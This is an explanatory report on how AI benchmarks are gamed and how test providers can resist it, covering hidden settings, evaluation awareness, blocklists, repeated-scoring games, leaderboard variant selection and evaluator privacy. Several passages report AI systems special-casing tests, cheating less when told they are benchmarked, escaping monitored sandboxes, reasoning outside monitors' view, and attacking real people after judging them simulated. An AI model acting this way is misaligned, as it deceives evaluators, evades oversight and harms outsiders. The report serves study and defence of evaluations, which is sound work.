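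An undisclosed setting is still easy to guess if it has only a few plausible values. One of the leaked settings was a number used in a well-known digital signature scheme, and the visible setting was the matching number from a closely related encryption scheme. A model that knows the field could list both without help. If there are eight plausible values, a program with special sections for four of them has an even chance of passing, and one that covers all eight is certain to pass. Gallego's experiment doesn't show models succeeding by guessing, since the special sections disappeared when the setting was no longer disclosed. But guessing would take little effort, and Gallego concludes that a hidden setting stays informative only if it is both undisclosed and impossible to enumerate, meaning that nobody can write a short list that includes it.

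Hidden tests are harder to game when they use unconventional values. GPT-5.5 had written special sections for grids with sides of 256, 1,024 and 2,048, all powers of two. Gallego's hidden grid had a side of 1,536, which matched none of them, and the program ran 12% slower than the original. In another task, Gallego changed the statistical pattern of the data, which a program can't easily identify from a label. Two models had made their programs 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast on evenly spread data, but only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast on lopsided data.

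Covering every possibility isn't always gaming. On one task, Opus 4.7 wrote a section for each of the three announced settings and tuned them all equally, and its gain persisted in the final test. That is good engineering if users will only ever need those three settings. It is a problem when a model tunes the settings that affect its score and neglects the others.

### What evaluation awareness is, and how common it is

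Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. In BrowseComp, it led the model to the answers. A safety test may have no answer to find, and the worry there is closer to the Volkswagen case, because a model that recognises the test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

Models are often good at telling tests from real use. In a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research, described by The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at this on transcripts of agents at work. Newer models raise the question unprompted. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the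 evaluators were reading that reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that the Singapore lab Neo Research had found the same behaviour in several Chinese models.

Wondering about a test in 96% of episodes doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work. To find that out, AISI would need to know how often the model also wonders whether it is being tested when it works with real users. Constant suspicion could even be harmless, if the model behaves well whenever it is in doubt.

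A model can also wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated, with worse results. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

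Publishing a safety test probably makes it easier to recognise. Papers and online discussions describe the well-known scenarios in detail, and a model trained on that text may recognise them even if the developer has filtered out the test items. The BrowseComp case partly supports this, because the model used public documentation to name the test. But the model had already become suspicious because of the question's style, and a secret question in the same style would presumably have looked just as odd. Fiat's timer didn't depend on knowledge of the test's details either. To measure how much secrecy helps, a provider would have to compare how often models recognise published and unpublished tests of the same kind, and none of these studies did that.

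Evaluators usually detect test awareness by reading what the model writes, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网科技 reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

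### Whether awareness changes behaviour

There is less evidence on behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they were behaving well to impress evaluators.

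Hsu and Arnesen think the reason may be what the models believed the tests were for. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model might take a restriction for a test of its persistence and work around it, when the test was whether it would stop. To check this, they changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the link between gaps and stated objectives, because the researchers controlled what the models were told.

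A more recent model did behave differently when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in a single environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. When the author added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work. It also conflicts less with Hsu and Arnesen's finding than it first appears to, because the added line reveals part of the test's objective (behaviour) as well as the fact that it is a test. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task that had an exploitable scorer but wasn't designed as a trap.

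*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos 5.2. The company used tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this apparent effect made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's earlier approach with Opus 4.6 might help. The company ran some of its safety tests while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test, which allows a direct comparison with the normal model.

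These results make one piece of CAISI's advice harder to follow. A rule in the prompt such as "do not look up the answers to this benchmark" reveals that the model is taking a test, and a similar hint cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths. The provider would then be measuring how the model behaves when warned. The provider could avoid some of this by phrasing the rule as a normal part of the job, such as asking for an original repair. Developers can also use evidence from outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

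### Blocklists, restricted web access and realism

A blocklist names the web pages or sites that a model may not open during a test. Anthropic used blocklists for BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, and printed the second list in the Opus 4.6 system card. The lists didn't catch everything, and a later check on Humanity's Last Exam found three more cases of cheating, which lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

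A blocklist can only cover copies that somebody knows about. When Opus 4.6 couldn't read the protected BrowseComp file in one place, it looked for another copy and found one on Hugging Face. Blocking a whole site is more thorough, but it also blocks material that people use for legitimate work. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. NIST doesn't say whether this was across whole benchmarks or only on questions whose answers had been available there. Part of the drop could reflect the loss of legitimate help, since Hugging Face also hosts models, data and documentation.

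The most drastic option is to cut the model off from the internet. Critics say the provider is then no longer testing the system people use, which could be a serious mistake when testing for dangerous abilities. An attacker will have the web, so a model that fails offline may look safer than it is. AISI had given its agents internet access in cybersecurity tests for this reason, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After agents used that access against real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design before resuming most of the work. The institute gave up some realism mainly to protect outsiders, rather than to stop answers leaking.

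Isolation also depends on the model staying inside the sandbox, the closed-off environment it works in. AISI asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all episodes. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, a provider that keeps an answer key on the same machine as the model, behind a weak barrier, runs a real risk that the model will reach it.

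The objection about realism applies much less to a narrow blocklist than to cutting off web access. Users with real questions don't have an answer key online, so removing the key from the test brings it closer to normal use. When Anthropic reran the 11 BrowseComp questions, the model could use the web except for the leaked material, and it still answered eight correctly. Where a provider has to cut off web access, it could also run a sample of the tasks online and publish both scores. The difference would combine the effect of leaked answers with the legitimate benefit of web access, and the provider would need to read the transcripts to separate them.

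## Why unpredictable tests are harder to game, and how repeated scores wear this away

In Gallego's experiment, a hidden setting was informative only if the models couldn't list what it might be. A developer preparing for a secret test faces similar uncertainty. It has months to train and usually knows roughly what kind of test is coming, but it has to guess the rest, and its guesses shape its training. A provider can use this uncertainty to encourage broader training, at least until the developer has seen enough results to guess well.

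### The evaluation game

Truong, Wang and colleagues model testing as a three-step game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The provider announces a scoring rule and how it will choose the tasks. The developer reads the announcement and trains a model. Then the provider chooses the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the provider wants a model that does well on everything people need, with each task weighted by how much it matters to society.

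It's easier here to think of a task as a kind of work than as a single question. If all fifty programs in the bug test are short pieces of Python, they cover one or two of the hundreds of tasks that matter to people who look for software faults. Neither the provider nor the developer knows about all of those tasks, but the developer may know of some that the provider has missed, because developers often have private tests.

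If the provider publishes a fixed list of tasks, the score depends only on those tasks, and the developer gets no credit for work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed public list can guarantee the best result for society. Any list could omit a task that matters a great deal and needs a different model, which the developer would have no reason to build. This problem remains even if nobody leaks a question. But the proof only rules out a guarantee, and public tests don't always produce narrow models. For example, training on Python faults may well help with faults in C.

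Suppose the provider says only that it will draw one task at random from its own collection, which the developer hasn't seen. The developer's best response is to maximise its expected score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to come up. If it thinks the provider might test C as well as Python, it will train on both. It will do this even if the provider has no C programs, because the developer doesn't know that.

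How well it works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that

max u(θ) − u(θ_M) ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃).

The left-hand side is society's loss, which is the gap between the developer's model, θ_M, and the best possible model in average performance on all the tasks that matter. On the right, μ is the weight society gives each task, and π̃ is the weight the developer expects the test to give it. B is the largest difference the choice of model can make on any single task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. It ranges from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The loss is therefore at most four times the largest possible difference on one task, multiplied by the mismatch between the weights the developer expects and those society gives.

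For example, say that four programming languages matter equally, at 25% each, but the developer expects the test to weight them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Turning one set of weights into the other means moving 20% of the weight, so the loss is at most 0.8B. That is a weak guarantee, since the loss can't exceed B anyway, and at a mismatch of 25% there is no guarantee left. (The proof is looser than it needs to be. Judging a model by the wrong weights misstates its value by at most B · TV, and this can happen twice, once for the best model and once for the developer's choice. So a bound of 2B · TV also holds, which gives 0.4B here.)

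Secrecy can therefore fail when a test's format is predictable. If every earlier test of a skill was multiple choice and in English, developers will probably expect the next one to be similar, and hiding its content gives them little reason to prepare for anything else.

In a single round, a developer that cares only about its expected score would train the same way whether the test used a few randomly drawn tasks or the provider's whole hidden collection. Its training is broader because it doesn't know what the collection contains. Drawing only a few tasks becomes important when the provider tests again.

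### What each round gives away

In the repeated version of the game, the provider draws k tasks from its collection each round and publishes the average score. The developer then sees those tasks and updates its beliefs about the collection. If it sees only Python tasks for a year, it will probably stop working on C.

The provider would like k to be large, because a score based on a few tasks is noisy. The variance of the average is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks, as long as k is small compared with the collection. If the model passes half the tasks and fails the other half, ten tasks give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 16 percentage points, and a hundred tasks give five. But a larger draw also teaches the developer more. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, and Truong and colleagues show that the loss is at most

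4B · kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter.

Suppose there are 1,000 such tasks. If the provider draws ten a round for ten rounds, the developer sees 100 and the bound is 4B × 100/1,100, or 0.36B. If it draws a hundred a round for four rounds, the developer sees 400 and the bound is 4B × 400/1,400, or 1.14B. Because this is above B, the theory no longer guarantees that the developer is training broadly, though it may still be doing so. With the tighter constant, the two bounds become 0.18B and 0.57B, so the second schedule would keep a modest guarantee.

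These figures depend on how firmly the developer holds its initial beliefs. The proof assumes that those beliefs match society's needs and that the developer holds them as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks. In the example, after 100 real observations, only one-eleventh of its belief comes from what it has observed. If it held its initial beliefs as firmly as if it had seen only 100 tasks, the share would be half.

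On the other hand, the bound can overstate the harm from what the developer learns. If the provider's collection matched society's needs, the developer could learn its make-up perfectly and society would lose nothing, because the harm comes from learning what the provider leaves out.

### Adding new kinds of task

Fresh questions therefore aren't enough. The maintainers of LiveBench, a public test, update it monthly, which makes memorising harder. But if the new questions test the same skills in the same proportions, developers can still learn what the test rewards. Truong and colleagues conclude that the provider has to find out what its test is missing and add it. They suggest looking for gaps in user reports of model failures and in audits of which languages and types of reasoning the test covers.

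In their model, the provider finds one gap per round, is more likely to find larger gaps, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near the gap. This makes the developer's older observations out of date, so its useful knowledge levels off at about k/ρ tasks. If k is ten tasks a round and ρ is a tenth, that is 100 tasks. The bound would then settle at 0.36B, however long the testing went on.

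Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They used 48 models' answers to estimate eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks that drew on them. The simulated provider knew about only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills. When the provider published its tasks, the developer had no reason to spend on the four skills the provider didn't know about, and publishing more of the same tasks didn't help. When the provider hid its tasks, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best possible result.

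Truong and colleagues then ran the game for 200 rounds. If the provider never added anything, the loss kept growing, and drawing more tasks made it grow faster. If the provider moved a tenth or a fifth of the weight in each round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. The worst combination was large draws with slow updates, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

The simulation mainly confirms that the mathematics works as expected when the developer has limited data. The real models supplied only the pattern of skills, and the simulated developer follows the same assumptions as the theorems. Nobody trained a model in response to a test, so the simulation isn't evidence about how companies behave.

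Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but its exact numbers aren't reliable. For 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks with ρ at 0.1 and a model that passes half, it gives about five tasks, and the resulting score would have a standard error of 22 points, which is too large for ranking models. The formula adds a variance, which is in squared units, to a loss that isn't, so the balance between them is somewhat arbitrary. In two simulations it gave 10 and 12 tasks when the best choices were 3 and 34, though in the second a wide range of choices did almost equally well. The general lesson is more useful than the numbers, namely that a provider can reveal more of its test if it updates the test faster.

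Fast updates are hard in practice. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### When openness gives better incentives

The argument for secret tests is much older than AI. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham wanted to hide the content of civil service exams from candidates, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote Bentham and work out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

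In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which one they find easier. The employer wants a reasonable amount of both. If the employer announces how it will reward each task, workers concentrate too much on the one they find easier. The employer can instead commit to a coin toss between two pay schemes, each favouring a different task. A worker who neglects one task then risks very low pay, so a worker who dislikes risk will balance the two.

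However, workers want compensation for the risk the coin toss adds. For any coin-toss scheme, some announced scheme gets the same total effort while exposing the worker to less risk. Openness is therefore better if the worker has no private knowledge to exploit, if the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks, or if the worker isn't cautious enough for the coin toss to produce effort on both. Secrecy works best when the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks, or when the worker is very cautious and the employer can measure performance accurately.

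Ederer and colleagues' condition that the developer be cautious seems to conflict with Truong and colleagues' evaluation game, where secrecy can help even though the developer doesn't mind risk. The two models differ in what the tester wants. Truong and colleagues' provider cares about average performance, so a developer that maximises its own expected average can serve it well. The average may be the wrong goal for a safety test, because a model that handles 99 kinds of dangerous request well and fails badly on one still has an excellent average. If the provider needs every area covered, Ederer and colleagues' condition becomes relevant, and secrecy works better the more the developer fears a bad result. A company that could lose permission to release its model probably does fear one, but a company that benefits only from coming first in a ranking may prefer to gamble on a few skills and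 hope the test covers them.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a tester who publishes the rule but leaves some of the outcome to chance. In one example, people have scores from 1 to 100 and deserve to pass if their true score is at least 50. Anyone can inflate their score, but each extra point uses up a third of the benefit of passing. If the pass mark is 50, people with 48 and 49 will inflate their scores to pass. A pass mark of 52 stops this, because anyone below 50 would need at least three extra points, which would use up the whole benefit. But people with 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, must then inflate their scores too.

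A lottery does better than a fixed pass mark. Suppose the tester passes everyone with 51 or more, two-thirds of people with 50 and one-third of people with 49. An extra point is then worth no more than the effort of gaining it, so nobody inflates their score. With one person at each score, the lottery makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, whereas with a pass mark of 52, deserving people between them waste effort equal to the value of one pass. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort inflation takes, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to inflate their score.

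However, such a rule is unstable. Once everyone has reported honestly, the tester can get perfect accuracy by breaking its promise and using a plain pass mark of 50. If people expect that, they will start inflating again. An AI test provider that has promised to draw ten tasks could similarly be tempted to run a hundred once the model is ready. It would get a more accurate score, but the developer would learn more for the next round.

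Braverman and Garg mention the legal objection that people with identical scores should get identical results. A developer whose model fails on an unlucky draw would presumably make the same complaint. They also doubt that secrecy is practical on its own, because "some information is bound to leak over time". They suggest it may be easier to make the measurements noisier than to make a tester stick to a lottery.

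In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to police patrols to make the case for announcing what a test contains. If the police can watch only a few roads, hiding the patrols may leave the risk of being caught on each road too low to deter anyone. Announcing where the patrols are would at least slow drivers down on those roads.

Imagine an exam that covers two of ten topics, so that each topic has a 20% chance of coming up. A student willing to study any topic with at least a 10% chance of coming up will learn all ten if the teacher keeps the choice secret, but only two if the teacher announces it. A student who finds studying harder and needs at least a 30% chance will learn nothing if the choice is secret, and two topics if it is announced. Lazear concludes that telling people exactly what will be tested is better for those who find learning hard.

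The cost of passing may vary more between requirements than between AI developers. A developer may skip an expensive safeguard if a secret test is unlikely to check for it, so a provider that considers the safeguard essential should probably announce that it will check. It can hide the rest of the test, or at least the individual questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends a similar mixture of public design and private content.

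### What scores reveal when the questions stay hidden

In the repeated game, the developer learns by looking at old tasks. A provider that never releases them slows this learning, but the developer still learns something from every score.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which developers know roughly what each benchmark covers but not how much each skill counts. When a score differs from what a developer predicted, the developer revises its guess about the weights, and it directs its research towards whatever it thinks benchmarks and customers reward. Moving from public benchmarks to private held-out ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills gained weight in the hidden version. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, because the simulation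 partly builds in the gap between scores and satisfaction.

A developer can also benefit from scores without learning anything from them, by publishing only the best of many variants. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main Chatbot Arena in a single month. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, the small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

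A developer might run 27 variants, each with a true ability of 50%, on a 500-item test and report only the best score. The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/500, or 2.24 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true ability, so the developer can expect to report about 54.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 tasks, the same selection would add about 3.6 points at scores of around 80%. That is more than half of what the top score gained in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

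Variants of one model tend to fail the same items, though, so their errors won't be fully independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the gain halves to about 2.2 points, because choosing between variants can exploit only the differences between their results.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect for the Arena but give two different figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena's operators disputed the simulation, and in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* they put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It also distinguishes luck from real differences in quality and says that part of a benchmark's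 job is to help developers find their best model.

The operators are right about the simulation, and their own figure, which implies a gain of about ten points from 27 equally good variants, is probably closer to the effect of luck. But that gain isn't negligible on a ranking where four models could fit between Singh and colleagues' two identical entries. Those entries also had wider margins of error than LMArena assumes. With that much noise, the gain from 27 variants would be about 20 points.

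The argument about real differences is less convincing. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so Arena voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. However, a developer that selects for this preference gets the variant that suits the Arena best, which isn't necessarily the best at other work, and Llama 4's customised entry shows that the two can differ widely.

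LMArena's main remedy was to keep collecting votes. If more than ten variants had been in testing at the same time, it would mark the score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes after the release. This reduces the effect of luck, because the winner's score has to hold up with new voters, but it doesn't remove a real advantage that exists only in the Arena. Arena (2026), as the organisation is now called, also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested early is identical to the one it plans to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until Arena can retest it.

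### Limits on submissions, and the Ladder

Limiting the number of variants a developer can test reduces the gain from luck. Testing three variants instead of 27 cuts the expected gain on the 500-item test from 4.5 points to 1.9. But the limit that Singh and colleagues propose applies only to variants tested at the same time, so a developer could still try 27 in nine batches of three. That is a good reason to publish every score too, as they propose.

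Developers can do more with repeated scores than pick the luckiest one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Competitors receive the test questions without the answers and submit lists of answers as often as the rules allow. After each submission they see their score on part of the test, and Kaggle bases the final ranking on the rest.

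Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. For each question, the attacker then submits the answer that most of the remaining lists give. These lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random lists would be enough to score about 60% on 500 questions. The attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

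Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit and rounds scores to five decimal places. The submission limit helps, since ten random lists would raise the score only to about 53%. But the attacker's gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it keeps growing as long as the test stays in use. The rounding is far too fine to stop the attack, which Blum and Hardt prove would work even if Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 1.6 points on a 4,000-question test.

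Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the competitor's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the competitor learns only that the new attempt wasn't a clear improvement. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin depends on how many answers changed. Suppose a new model correctly answers 30 of the 500 items that the old one got wrong, but misses 20 that the old one got right. Its score is two points higher, which exceeds the required margin of about 1.4 points, so the Ladder reports the new score. If it had gained 27 items and lost 23, the improvement would be only 0.8 points and the Ladder would repeat the old score.

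This blocks the attack because random lists seldom beat the previous best by enough. Each success also raises the score that the next list must beat, so the number of successes grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Kaggle's method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed small, at about the level expected by chance from picking the best of many random lists.

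They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder would have caught gaming.

For a small AI test, the Ladder's formal guarantee is weak. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the error stays within about 40 points, although the experiments suggest that the real error would be much smaller. The Ladder also doesn't remove the gain from testing 27 equally good variants. Blum and Hardt prove that no method of reporting scores from the same test items can fully avoid this kind of error, even if competitors choose all their submissions in advance. A provider that wants to remove this error has to retest the winner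 on new items, as Arena does with new votes.

The Ladder could also hide a drop in safety performance, because it keeps showing a developer's best score. If a new model did worse than its predecessor on a safety test, the published score wouldn't change. A provider could avoid this by giving regulators every score while showing the developer only the Ladder's output. That would limit what the developer learns from scores, but the developer would still receive the questions if the test ran through its own API.

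## Who can see the questions and who can see how the test is used

Suppose the provider of the bug test wants to try it on a commercial model. It opens an account with the developer, sends the fifty programs through the API, collects the replies and grades them on its own computer. Afterwards, the provider and the developer hold very different records of the run.

| | What the developer can see | What the provider can see |
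|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every program, word for word | The same |
| Outputs | Every reply, plus any reasoning the API hides | The replies, and sometimes the reasoning |
| Account | Who holds the account and pays the bill | Nothing about who reads the logs |
| Timing | When each program arrives, and whether it comes back later | How long each reply takes |
| Model version | Exactly which model answered, with which settings | The name the API returns |
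| Scores | Whatever the provider reveals or the developer can work out | All of them |

The provider can keep the answer key to itself, but a developer that has the programs and the model's replies can still find the faulty lines and grade the run, even if the provider never reveals the score. The developer sees more in tests of agents, because after each step the next prompt sent through the API includes whatever the model has just seen on the provider's machine, including file names, error messages and the text of any script it has opened.

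Fifty short programs arriving together from an evaluator's account are also easy to recognise as a test. Once a model is on sale, the test provider can sign up as an ordinary customer and spread the programs over several weeks. It can't do this before release, because the developer has to grant it special access.

The provider knows least about the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology before it reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a log event separate from the answer. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the tester had chosen to let Opus 4.8 answer. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18%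 on GPQA-Diamond with the substitute answers and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Because Anthropic recorded each switch, a careful tester could separate the two models' answers. If a developer swapped models without leaving a record, the provider would have only the model's name to identify what it had tested.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict between the two sides with sets. Let I_M be everything the model's owner knows and I_E everything the evaluator knows. Each side has a private set, P_M or P_E, which is the part of its own knowledge that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, which is the part of the other side's knowledge that it may ask for so that the evaluation can go ahead. There is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, or the other way round. The problem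 is mutual if both are true:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

(The paper's explanation of the first expression in words swaps the two sides, but the symbols are right.)

In the bug test, the first overlap includes the training data. The provider would like to search it for the fifty programs, while the developer has commercial reasons to hide it and may also fear copyright claims. The second overlap is harder to find, because the developer has no real need to read the programs. But Bucknall and colleagues also count knowledge of what the other side is doing as information, and the developer wants to know that the provider is keeping to the agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to look at the prompts that make up the test.

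The definition covers conflicts of interest better than it covers doubt about what the other side has done. A developer that deletes the prompts would be glad for the provider to know. Neither side wants to hide anything in that case, so the sets don't overlap, but the provider still can't tell whether the developer deleted the prompts. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this by including assurances among the things each side may require, but an assurance is useful only if the side receiving it has reason to believe it. Most of the usual protections for test items don't provide that reason.

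### Why developers watch evaluators

Developers have good reasons to monitor evaluators' queries. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can use them to work out details of its architecture, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could spot such attempts from the pattern of the queries. Evaluators may also have permission to do things that ordinary customers may not do under the terms of use, such as trying to get instructions for an attack. Developers then want to check during the test that evaluators are staying within that permission.

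A test for dangerous abilities looks much like misuse when only the prompts are visible. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy page for its strongest models, says the company needs to keep prompts for a while because some misuse is visible only across many requests. By default, it stores prompts and replies for at least 30 days, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation. A test of dangerous abilities is more likely than most tests to trigger such an investigation, so the most sensitive questions could stay on the developer's computers the longest.

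Developers can also watch in order to help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment on a 2023 audit by METR, which was then called ARC (and has no connection with the ARC Prize discussed below). Anthropic said that "we could have helped ARC be more successful" if Anthropic had known more about the evaluator's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would prefer the developer to give the evaluator more information about the model, even if the evaluator then wastes some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Sharing information works for general advice, such as which settings bring out a model's best work, but it works less well when a particular run has failed for an obscure technical reason, because someone then has to look at what happened in that run.

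A different objection is that evaluators need oversight too, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators, or that the amount of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the test is. Either would let someone check the test without showing it to the developer whose model is taking it.

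### Contracts and zero data retention

Test providers usually protect their questions with a contract in which the developer promises to keep them confidential and not train on them. The provider can take legal action over a breach, but the contract does little to help it detect one, because the logs are on the developer's computers. A non-profit with a small legal budget may also hesitate to sue a company whose next model it hopes to test.

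Zero data retention goes further, because a developer can't later train on prompts it hasn't stored. But the provider can't tell from the fifty replies it receives whether the developer deleted the prompts. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues said it wasn't clear whether developers used zero data retention for external evaluations, or whether anybody could verify it. Even an honest developer could accidentally keep a copy in an error log or a backup.

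A provider could try to catch a breach by planting a decoy, such as a program containing an invented fact, and sending it to only one developer. If a later model reproduces the fact, somebody has probably kept the prompt. If it doesn't, the provider has learned very little, because models often fail to memorise something that appears only once in their training data.

Even a full zero-retention agreement covers only storage. Under Anthropic's, classifiers still scan every prompt as it arrives. A developer can also decline to offer zero retention, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a mandatory 30-day retention period. This was a problem for ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, because its policy requires a zero-retention agreement with every company whose models it tests. The Batch reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and said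 it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions.

Anthropic softened the rule less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Retention is still the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their "own internal business applications". A public benchmark may not count as one. Anthropic can withdraw the option, and it plans to replace it with a system that combines automated monitoring with storage in a cloud the customer controls. That system would be better for test providers than storage by the developer, although Anthropic's monitoring would still process the questions. CX Today also reports that OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

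ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It doesn't give the retention terms for each test, but ARC Prize's policy has no exception for Anthropic, so the two organisations presumably agreed on zero retention.

### ARC-AGI's semi-private set

ARC Prize assumes that its unpublished questions may still leak. In an ARC-AGI task, the model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to work out the rule behind them. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, plus public tasks for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The semi-private tasks are also unpublished but "carry some risk of leakage" because ARC Prize has sent them to commercial models through their developers' APIs.

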